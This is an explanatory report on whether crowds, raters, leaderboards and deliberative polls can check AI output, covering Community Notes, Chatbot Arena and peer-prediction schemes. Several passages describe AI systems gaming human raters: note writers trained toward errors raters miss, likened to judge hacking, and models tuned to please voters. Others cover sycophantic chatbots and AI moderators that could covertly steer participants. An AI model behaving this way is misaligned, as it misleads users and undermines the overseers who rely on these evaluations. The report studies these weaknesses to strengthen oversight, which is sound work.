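A partial judgment carries less information than a full answer, so matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A partial ones, where A is the AI's accuracy. In this example that is about 3.9, so the 300 rejections are worth about 78 complete diagnoses. The number of partial judgments needed grows with the number of fields. When Yin and colleagues tried the method on fewer than 500 company reports from 16 industries, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. On a much larger set of medical abstracts in a few disease categories, the method estimated accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% they got from full answers.

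This approach avoids asking a non-expert to choose between two arguments that neither side can simplify. But it works only if someone can turn the question into a list of options with exactly one right answer, which wouldn't be possible for a patient with both heart and kidney disease. It also measures how often the AI is wrong without finding most of the errors, since about 60 of the 90 would remain hidden. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgments from answer keys, so their specialists never made mistakes. Real specialists would, and each time one of these four ruled out a correct diagnosis, the estimate would include three errors the AI hadn't made.

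## Can many raters catch false or misleading AI output?

A crowd of raters can catch false claims, including AI's, when most raters check the claim and can recognise the mistake. It misses mistakes that most raters overlook, however many people vote. On X, formerly Twitter, AI now writes about half the fact-checking notes that users see, and volunteers still decide which ones to publish.

Raters who check AI summaries have many hallucinations to catch, meaning claims that the source document doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which the latest models from four leading AI companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026. Unlike the judges of a debate, readers of these summaries have no second AI to point out weak spots.

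### Laypeople and professional fact-checkers

The best early evidence for crowds comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook gave the researchers 207 news articles that its software had flagged, for instance because they looked likely to be false or were spreading fast. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. In the crowd, 1,128 Americans each rated how accurate 20 articles seemed after reading only the headlines and opening lines. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small, politically balanced groups.

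The ratings of any two fact-checkers correlated at 0.62 on average. When laypeople could see who had published the article, the ratings of groups of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and those of groups of 22 correlated at 0.66. Small crowds therefore seemed to agree with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agreed with one another.

The comparison favors the crowd, though, because averaging three fact-checkers removes some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than any one of them. A fourth fact-checker whose correlation with each of the others was the usual 0.62 would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average (0.62 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.62)/3]). By that standard, the crowd did well but fell slightly short of a professional fact-checker.

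A crowd of 26 rated a true article higher than one that wasn't true 86% of the time. The figure was just over 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and about 76% for the rest.

AI's results on similar tasks are mixed. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared chatbots' verdicts on 100 posts from 2025 with those of human fact-checkers. The Grok bot on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok available to developers did better, and the gap between them and the fact-checkers could be due to chance. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models did poorly on more than 6,000 political claims unless researchers supplied good evidence. Neither test included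 a crowd of laypeople, so they can't show whether AI or a crowd is more accurate. Models have also improved since these tests, which is presumably not true of people who read only headlines.

### How Community Notes decides

Community Notes is X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Under a simple majority vote, the political side with more raters would decide which notes appear.

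Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula. The algorithm predicts the rating that person u will give note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm learns these from past ratings, and in practice the viewpoints largely match the political left and right. The remaining term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and politics would predict. X publishes the note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks.

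Suppose that μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for everyone, and that f is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Ninety people on the left rate a note helpful, and ten on the right rate it not helpful. The note has 90% support, but the values that fit these ratings are iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = −0.5, so X doesn't publish it. If 70% of each side rated another note helpful and the rest rated it not helpful, it would have iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0, and X would publish it.

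The algorithm also sets a higher bar for notes with few ratings. In effect, it adds about nine ratings of zero to each note. After the adjustments for generosity and viewpoint, the actual ratings must average about 0.44 for a note with 100 ratings, but 0.76 for a note with 10.

This caution keeps many good notes from appearing. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6%. Laprevotte reconstructed the algorithm and found 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only on iₙ. About a third of them would have passed with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. He proposes publishing a note once it has stronger support on both sides than several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, which raters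 judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published.

### When AI writes the notes

X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025, following the design in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of published notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the largest AI writer, which belongs to X, wrote 52% of the notes published in June, and that the daily number of published notes rose by 86% in the first year of AI writing. They work for the company that runs X, but the data on notes and ratings are public.

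Two outside studies compared AI notes with human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using ratings from 42,521 people.

| | AI notes | Human notes | Source |
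|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that X published | 18.0% | 8.9% | R Street Institute |
| Ratings spent per published note | 304 | 908 | R Street Institute |
| Favourable ratings that praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | Li and Bakker |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% | Li and Bakker |
| Critical ratings that called the note incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | Li and Bakker |

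Publication rates are a poor guide to quality because they depend on timing. Li and Bakker's AI notes usually arrived after the human ones and received fewer ratings, and X published a smaller share of them (13% against 18%). Raters still preferred the AI notes. Politically moderate raters scored them about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, and the advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, especially the right. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the pairs got equal ratings, and the AI note was rated higher in about 54% of the rest.

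These ratings measure what people find helpful rather than what is true. Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and neutral tone but called them incorrect about as often as they did human notes. The AI tended to take jokes and opinions literally and correct them, which explains many of the complaints that a note was unnecessary.

Raters have caught some obvious AI errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found an AI note claiming that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021 and another calling him a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing. They never approved a third AI note, which wrongly dated a video of a 2025 protest to 2017. But screenshots of the draft spread, and a US senator repeated the claim.

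X's AI writer learns from the raters who judge it. Miller and colleagues trained one model on past ratings to write notes that people would find helpful, and another to reject drafts that they probably wouldn't. The system also withdraws a note when early ratings, sometimes as few as three, suggest that it will fail. Using ratings this way saves volunteers' time, but it also rewards errors that raters tend to miss, much as training against a debate judge can lead to judge hacking. Because one system writes half the published notes, a flaw in it can affect thousands of them.

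### What the raters miss

In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether volunteers for X's Community Notes avoid false claims that are hard to check. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note, and asked 382 people how believable each post was and how hard it would be to check. X had published a note on 10.5% of the posts rated easy to check, but on only 4.6% of those rated both plausible and hard to check.

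People proposed about as many notes on the hard posts as on the easy ones, but fewer people rated them. The best note on one of the hardest posts got about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on one of the easiest. Raters were no more likely to call notes on hard posts incorrect. An AI fact-check of all 2,250 posts found no sign that the hard ones were more often true and so didn't need a note. Notes on hard posts cited fewer sources, which may explain part of the gap. The estimates are rough, because only two people judged each post's difficulty and they often disagreed.

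Raters share a habit of skipping claims that are hard to check, so recruiting more people with the same habit won't remove the bias. Balancing the crowd politically won't remove it either if both sides skip the same posts. This matters for AI output because better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be plausible and slow to check.

Community Notes can also fail when only one side believes a false claim, because raters from the two sides may not agree on a note correcting it. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts falsely said that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. A news agency's feed had updated his total a minute after his main rivals', and he had received 21,870 votes in the two updates. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*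 (DiResta, 2026) reports 60 proposed notes on posts with about 25 million views between them. X published none of the 51 notes that correctly debunked the claim. Most had plenty of ratings, but the two sides didn't agree.

The same rule also blocked a false note. X's AI note-drafting tool had confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking what it meant, and its first draft supported the rumour. Requiring agreement across political lines stops one side from publishing its own mistakes, but it also lets that side block corrections. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a post is true. Published notes deserve more trust, since an earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, though it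 came out before AI writers joined.

### Recognising AI-written text

Crowds have done very well at the narrower task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote something. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, tested people on 300 non-fiction articles, some written by humans and the rest by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one article. It beat most of the automatic detectors tested, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text to disguise it.

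With a sample of 300 articles, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%. Voting probably contributed a lot to the low observed error rate. If five judges were each right 93% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong on about one article in 300.

All three models are now old, and the result may not hold for 2026 models. The judges relied heavily on particular words, along with subtler signs that are hard to assess with software. If a new model stopped using those words, all five judges could start missing its articles at the same time. The task also has little to do with accuracy, since a reader can correctly identify an AI article without knowing whether its claims are true.

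### Voting on chatbots

Millions of people have never rated a fact-checking note but could easily say which of two chatbot answers they like better. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns such choices into a public ranking of AI models. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then gives each model the score that best fits all the votes. If model A's score is higher than model B's by D points, the chance that A wins a vote is

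1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of votes between them, and one with a 15-point lead wins 52%. The formula also ranks models that were never compared directly. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C as often, the 2-to-1 odds multiply to 4 to 1, so A should beat C four times out of five.

Most of these questions have no answer key, so the votes measure what people prefer. Suppose one model is always right, and a second is wrong on a fifth of the questions but has a more appealing style, such as a friendly tone, neat formatting or praise for the user's question. Half of voters notice when the second model makes a mistake, and they reject that answer. Otherwise, voters choose its answer 60% of the time. The second model then wins 54% of the votes (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6) and ranks 28 Elo points higher.

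After 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the two models could still be tied. By 10,000 votes it falls to about 1 point, and the less accurate model is clearly ahead. Pooling averages out the voters' individual noise but not the taste they share, so more votes only make the wrong ranking more certain. The more accurate model would rank higher only if more than five in six voters noticed the mistakes.

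In April 2025 Meta's model Maverick reached second place on the site, which puzzled users because they didn't find it that good. The likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it gave users. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers.

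Companies can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a margin of error of 20 points, the best would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. New votes after release would gradually correct that error, but Meta would still have picked the version that best suited Arena's voters. Arena also showed some companies' models to users more often, which gave those companies more data to train on. In the best case, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's performance on a test with similar questions. The researchers had a stake in the matter. According to a passage that Willison quotes, they began investigating when Arena seemed to be showing their own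 model too rarely.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised improvements but disputed several of the findings. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that larger companies simply submitted more. It also rejected the charge that one model had received substantially different scores when its makers entered it twice. The scores were 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of about 20 points or more, so LMArena was right that chance could explain the gap.

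Arena has since published its ranking code and some of its data, and it has logged changes to its method since July 2025. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, limits its listings to models that are generally available to the public. That should stop a company from ranking with a version that nobody else can use. A company could still train its public model to please Arena's voters, and the model would then rank higher even if the votes were counted fairly.

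## What can deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies check?

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies can check whether AI systems behave as the public would want them to if it had studied the choices, but they are less suited to checking whether an AI's answers are true. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford have run several deliberative polls on AI, mostly with Meta. Participants usually accepted what chatbots and AI agents might do as long as users knew about it and could control it. Meta says the results influenced its products, but most of the evidence for this comes from Meta.

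### How a deliberative poll works

Few people study policy questions closely, because one person's opinion hardly affects the outcome. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?* calls this "rational ignorance" and argues that ordinary polls therefore record surface impressions of headlines. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they learned about an issue and discussed it.

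Suppose a city wants to know whether residents would support charging drivers to enter the centre. The organisers survey a random sample of residents and invite them to a weekend event. Participants receive a briefing on the arguments for and against the charge, and advisers with different views check it for balance. They then discuss the charge in small groups, where a moderator makes sure everyone gets a turn. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the survey again.

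A control group answers both surveys but doesn't attend the event. If support for the charge rises by 12 points among participants and by 5 points in the control group, perhaps because smog was in the news that week, the event accounts for about 7 points of the participants' change.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly also choose members by lot and give them evidence, but the members usually meet over several weekends and write recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country allow abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year by about two to one. Assembly members can propose ideas that the organisers never considered, while participants in a deliberative poll can only rate the proposals in front of them. But poll participants don't have to agree, and they answer the final survey privately, so they are under less pressure to go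 along with the group.

### What people said about chatbots and agents

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran all four polls below. Meta took part in three of them, which it calls Community Forums. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the other, which was about a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare.

| Date | Participants | Subject |
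|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should treat their users |
| October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How personal and humanlike AI agents should be |
| October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's AI law |
| November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | What AI agents should be allowed to do |

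*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for the 2023 poll. Participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals in online video groups. In both Brazil and the US, opinion changed most on whether chatbots should use someone's past conversations without telling them. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Before | After | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
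|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In the German poll, people who never joined a discussion changed their opinions about half as much as those who did, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Without this control group, the poll would have seemed to change opinions almost as much as the Brazilian one.

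In Germany, the largest change relative to the control group was a 1.01-point rise in support for chatbots that get their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. In Spain, it was a 0.99-point rise in support for chatbots that remember conversations if users know about it and can delete them. The share of participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54% in Spain and fell from 42% to 40% in Germany.

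Most opinions changed little. About 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control groups (36 proposals in four countries) were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them. For example, before the discussions, 68% to 78% of participants, depending on the country, wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance, and 73% to 78% did afterwards.

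The later polls asked about agents, which can act for a user as well as talk. In 2024, participants liked agents that remember past conversations and respond to emotions, especially if users could control these features, according to *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The November 2025 poll also involved Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, though they were more open to this if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The lab planned another round with more companies for later in 2026.

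### When the question has a right answer

Researchers can use factual questions to test whether discussion makes a crowd more accurate. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) did this with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first estimated eight quantities alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

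Complete answers came from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first guesses. A second chance to think doesn't explain this improvement, because second guesses reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on questions that nobody discussed.

Navajas and colleagues found that a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first guesses. Discussion improved accuracy only when they pooled the answers of several groups. It made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. It also reduced the bias shared by people's first guesses.

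An invented example shows how four groups can beat more than a thousand individuals. Suppose individuals' guesses are 60 units too low on average and have a variance of 10,000. Suppose also that discussion halves the bias to 30 and that the groups' answers have a variance of 4,900.

| What the organiser averages | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 5 people's first guesses | 60² + 10,000/5 = 5,600 |
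| 1,400 people's first guesses | 60² + 10,000/1,400 ≈ 3,607 |
| 1 group's answer | 30² + 4,900 = 5,800 |
| 4 groups' answers | 30² + 4,900/4 = 2,125 |

A good discussion can reduce a shared bias that adding more people can't remove. In Navajas and colleagues' second experiment, 100 students in groups of five said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, rather than averaging their guesses or following whoever had seemed most confident at the start. The average of four of these groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of the whole Buenos Aires crowd.

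The crowd estimates of students in Zurich didn't improve when the students saw one another's guesses but couldn't exchange reasons. People who judged AI debates didn't become more accurate either, even though they could exchange reasons. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports individuals' accuracy after they talked in one group, whereas in Buenos Aires the largest gains came from pooling several groups.

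In Buenos Aires, Navajas and colleagues compared the groups with the crowd's mean after removing the most extreme guesses. The median might have been harder to beat, since it was far more accurate than the mean on some questions in Zurich. The Buenos Aires experiment also asked questions that a frontier AI can answer, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, so it can't show that discussion would help people catch such a system's mistakes.

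### When it doesn't

Whether a chatbot should flirt with its users depends partly on facts, such as whether flirting chatbots make people lonelier. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much freedom users should have. Researchers can't look up the answer, so supporters of deliberative polls claim that the results have authority because of how participants reached them.

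*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends this claim, arguing that people who want different outcomes can still accept the same procedure as fair, much as two football teams can agree on the rules. Participants also learn about the issue and hear from people they might otherwise never meet. If they change their minds, they usually do so for reasons they accept, not because someone tricked them.

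This is a good argument for preferring a deliberative poll to a quick survey, or to a company deciding alone how its chatbot treats millions of people. It doesn't show that the participants are right. Someone who didn't take part might also ask why the opinions of a few hundred strangers should count for more than her own. The usual reply is that the participants were people like her who had more time to think, so who took part matters a great deal.

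In 2023, the polling firm YouGov recruited people for a deliberative poll on AI by interviewing 16,344 members of panels that anyone could join. About a third were interested, and 1,545 of the 3,974 people it invited completed the event. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's mix of ages, genders and education levels, but this can't correct for an unusual interest in AI. About 60% of the US participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. In a Pew Research Center survey that July, only 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues found that people who hadn't used chatbots held broadly similar views but were generally more cautious, so the poll probably made the public look somewhat keener on AI than it was.

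The control group was also an imperfect comparison. About 74% of its members completed the second survey, but only 39% of the people invited to the event did so, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from those who aren't. In Germany, the two groups already disagreed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, when chance would produce about two. The largest gap was 1.1 points, as large as the biggest changes the poll found.

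Small samples are a further problem. If half of the 52 Colorado participants support a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Discussion makes the effective sample even smaller, because one persuasive member can move a whole group. Meta's forums use groups of 8 to 10 people. If changes of opinion within a group of nine have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula for shared errors each group is equivalent to five independent people, and the 393 US participants are equivalent to about 218. Chang and colleagues used standard tests that treat every participant as independent, so a few more of their significant results may be due to luck.

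The organisers also decide what people discuss. In 2023, the proposals covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether Meta should put them in its apps. Several proposals came in pairs, one in which users knew what the chatbot was doing and one in which they didn't. Few people would choose not to know, so this wording may partly explain why participants valued transparency so highly. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no briefing can be completely neutral, because someone has to choose what goes into it. They add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that its results can go out of date, especially on a subject that changes as quickly as AI.

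### Did anyone change a decision?

A deliberative poll can't check a company that ignores its results. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that the 2023 results guided how the company notifies users about AI, what its chatbots remember and its choice of a more neutral default style. Meta is more specific about an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality, which had more than 6,300 participants in 32 countries. It says this forum "played a direct role" in the decision to offer creators mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds.

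These claims are plausible, but it is hard to know what Meta would have done without the forums. Many companies would add notifications or a moderation tool anyway. A plan that a company published before a poll and changed because of the results would be better evidence, especially if the change cost the company money.

Romantic chatbots were a harder test, because a company that follows the public's wishes on them may lose users' attention. A large majority of participants in all four countries said that chatbots should avoid romance with anyone. Nearly two years later, in August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed those passages. The poll may have influenced notifications, but it didn't prevent Meta from allowing these conversations.

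Anthropic has used public input more directly, to write principles for a model. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which the company and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to draft a "constitution". This is a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge and revise its own answers. Participants suggested principles online and voted on one another's suggestions. About half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias on a standard test.

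When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for the rights of disabled people. The influence is clearer than in Meta's case because Anthropic named the principle and its source. But it was only one principle, and Anthropic chose it. The participants didn't study a balanced briefing or discuss the principles in groups, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a deliberative poll.

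Since 2017, Mongolian law has required a deliberative poll before parliament considers amending the constitution. No AI company has a comparable duty before it changes how its models behave. A company can choose the subject and timing of any poll it holds, and decide afterwards which results to act on.

### When AI runs the discussion

AI already moderates Stanford's online groups. The software manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk, steps in when someone is rude and moves the group through the agenda. This lets the organisers run many groups at once without training a moderator for each. The Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta are also studying whether AI could pick out the main themes of discussions as they happen.

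The risk depends on which job the AI does. If it summarises a discussion badly, the organisers may miss a minority's reasons for objecting, but the final survey still records how many people objected. If it writes a slanted briefing, the survey can't correct for the slant, because the briefing changes the opinions the survey measures. Pooling many groups doesn't help either if they all read the same briefing. The groups in Buenos Aires shared no briefing, which helped them make different mistakes.

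In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with small groups. Members wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Members then criticised the draft they liked best, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The final statements also included points from people in the minority. However, people can agree on a statement that is wrong, and the study did not test whether agreement made them better informed.

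Hewitt and colleagues compared how newer chatbots and deliberative polls change people's opinions. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals before and after chatting with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A randomly chosen quarter chatted about travel instead of policy. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could check whether the chats changed opinions in the same direction as the polls had.

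Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with a chatbot, but not after people talked about travel. The average chat lasted 10 minutes, compared with a weekend for a poll. This match doesn't show that the chatbots were unbiased. The poll results were already public, so the models may have learned from them, or both methods may have presented people with the same popular arguments.

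After the chats, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was practically unchanged (+0.03 points on the 10-point scale), whereas in the original polls it had shrunk by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, though they did not test this explanation. A chatbot can explain the other side's arguments, but people may find them easier to dismiss than if an opponent made them in person.

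These chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone. In a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training and instructions could make models considerably more persuasive. The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. An organiser who wanted a particular result could therefore use an AI moderator to push participants towards it, and they might not notice.

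The conflict of interest is greatest when the poll is about AI. More than half of the proposals in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment concerned how chatbots should behave, so the chatbots were influencing opinions about their own design. The researchers say it would be especially worrying if a model moved people away from a deliberative poll's result in a direction that benefits its maker. Replacing one company's model with another's might not reveal a problem, because all six models changed opinions in much the same way.

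Organisers could look for slant by giving a random half of the groups a briefing or moderator from a different source, such as a panel of human experts. If the two halves reached different conclusions, the organisers would know that the source mattered, though not which one was slanted. But this test needs far more people than most polls have. Judging by the precision of the 2023 results, splitting the US sample in half would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 points or more. The largest change the US discussions produced, relative to the control group, was 0.6 points.

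## Can collective judgment work where no answer will be revealed?

Collective judgment can work without a revealed answer, but only if something else gives people a reason to answer honestly, such as occasional expert checks or a panel they trust to be accurate. In one experiment, people offered prizes for predicting superforecasters' answers made forecasts about as accurate as those of people offered prizes for being right. In another, players paid for matching one another mostly settled on a meaningless answer. Two newer ideas, self-resolving markets and market making, are still proposals, although researchers have tried a simplified version of market making on AI models.

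Many questions about AI have no set date when the answer will be known. If a hospital rejects an AI's treatment plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. If an engineer approves code with a hidden flaw, years may pass before anyone notices.

### Paying people for matching others

Peer prediction pays each person according to how their answer compares with other people's. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested it in *Trick or Treat* with a game for more than 3,000 online players. The players in a group all visit the same house on Halloween. The house is one of two types, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player secretly receives one candy, then tells a clown which candy it was. In one version, the clown pays as follows.

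| | Another player claims M&M's | Another player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player's own candy is a clue to what the others received. Suppose someone gets M&M's and so estimates a 60% chance that another player did too. If the others are honest, that person earns more on average by truthfully claiming M&M's (0.6 × $1.50 + 0.4 × $0.10 = $0.94) than by claiming gummy bears (0.6 × $0.30 + 0.4 × $1.20 = $0.66).

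But if everybody claims M&M's every time, each player earns $1.50, compared with an average of $0.91 if everyone is honest. No player can earn more by answering differently, and the clown learns nothing about the house. Most players in games of this kind settled on one answer, even though they couldn't talk to each other. Gao and colleagues then changed the payments so that unanimous players would earn only $0.15 and honest ones about $0.50. Players stopped agreeing on a single answer, but they still weren't honest. When pay didn't depend on other players' claims, most people told the truth.

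The game made lying unusually easy, since players had 20 or 30 rounds to learn from one another and the instructions said that any claim was acceptable. Reviewers who answer once and care about the result might be more honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* offers a theoretical fix, a 2016 design that pays more for honesty than for any other stable pattern of answers. Judging by the candy game, though, higher pay for honesty may not be enough.

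A simpler remedy is to have a trusted expert check some of the answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that random checks give stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes while using fewer expert judgments. Suppose a careful reviewer puts in effort worth 50 cents per judgment and is right 90% of the time, while a guesser is right half the time. If the expert checks one judgment in ten, a bonus of more than $12.50 for each checked judgment that is correct makes the effort worthwhile (0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) × $12.50 = $0.50). This only works if an expert can judge the sampled answers, which may not be true of the most advanced AI work.

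### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Prelec, who later helped devise the surprisingly popular rule, proposed another way to reward honesty. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other is

ln(share who gave this answer / share people predicted).

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives an example in which people predict that 25% will choose an answer and 50% do. Everyone who chose it scores ln 2, or 0.69. If they had predicted 75%, the score would be −0.41.

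The method works because a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Suppose a large group reviews an AI's plan, which is equally likely to be flawed or sound. If it is flawed, 60% of reviewers will notice a problem. If it is sound, 20% will think they see one anyway. A reviewer who sees a problem should predict that 50% of the others do too, and one who sees nothing should predict 33%. If everyone else is honest, each answer scores as follows.

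| | Score for answering "flawed" | Score for answering "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is flawed | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| The plan is sound | −0.59 | +0.24 |
| Average expected by a reviewer who saw a problem | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Average expected by a reviewer who saw none | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of reviewer do best by reporting what they saw, and the organiser never has to know whether the plan is flawed. (The predicted share here is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of people's predictions.)

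Reviewers can still avoid the work by all answering "sound" and predicting that everyone else will, in which case each scores zero. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, the reviewers' scores always add up to zero, so an honest group earns no more in total than a lazy one.

Some evidence suggests that the method helps in surveys. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum determined their reward. That suggests they answered more honestly, but honest people can still be wrong about whether a plan is safe.

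In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) also used the method to train an AI model, treating many of its answers as the crowd and rewarding surprisingly common ones. The trained model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time instead of 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. This training can make a model report what it believes, but it can't correct a false belief that shows up in all its answers.

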